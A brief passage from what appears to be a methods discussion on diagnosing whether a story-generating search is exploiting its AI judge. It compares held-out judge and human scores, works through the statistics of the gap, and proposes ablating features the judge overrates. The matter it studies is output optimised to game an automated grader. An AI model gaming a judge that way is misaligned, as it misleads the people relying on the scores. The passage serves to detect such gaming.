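A held-out judge that can't detect improvement would also stay at 6.9, but then the human ratings would have risen. If the difference between judge and human scores has a variance of 0.8 per story, the change in the human gap across 20 stories has a standard error of about 0.28, so an increase of 1.0 is unlikely to be chance. Rater drift remains possible until the raters rescore some early stories. If the raters' standards haven't changed, the designers can read the new elites with the largest gaps, guess which feature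 the search judge is overrating, and test the guess by removing that feature.
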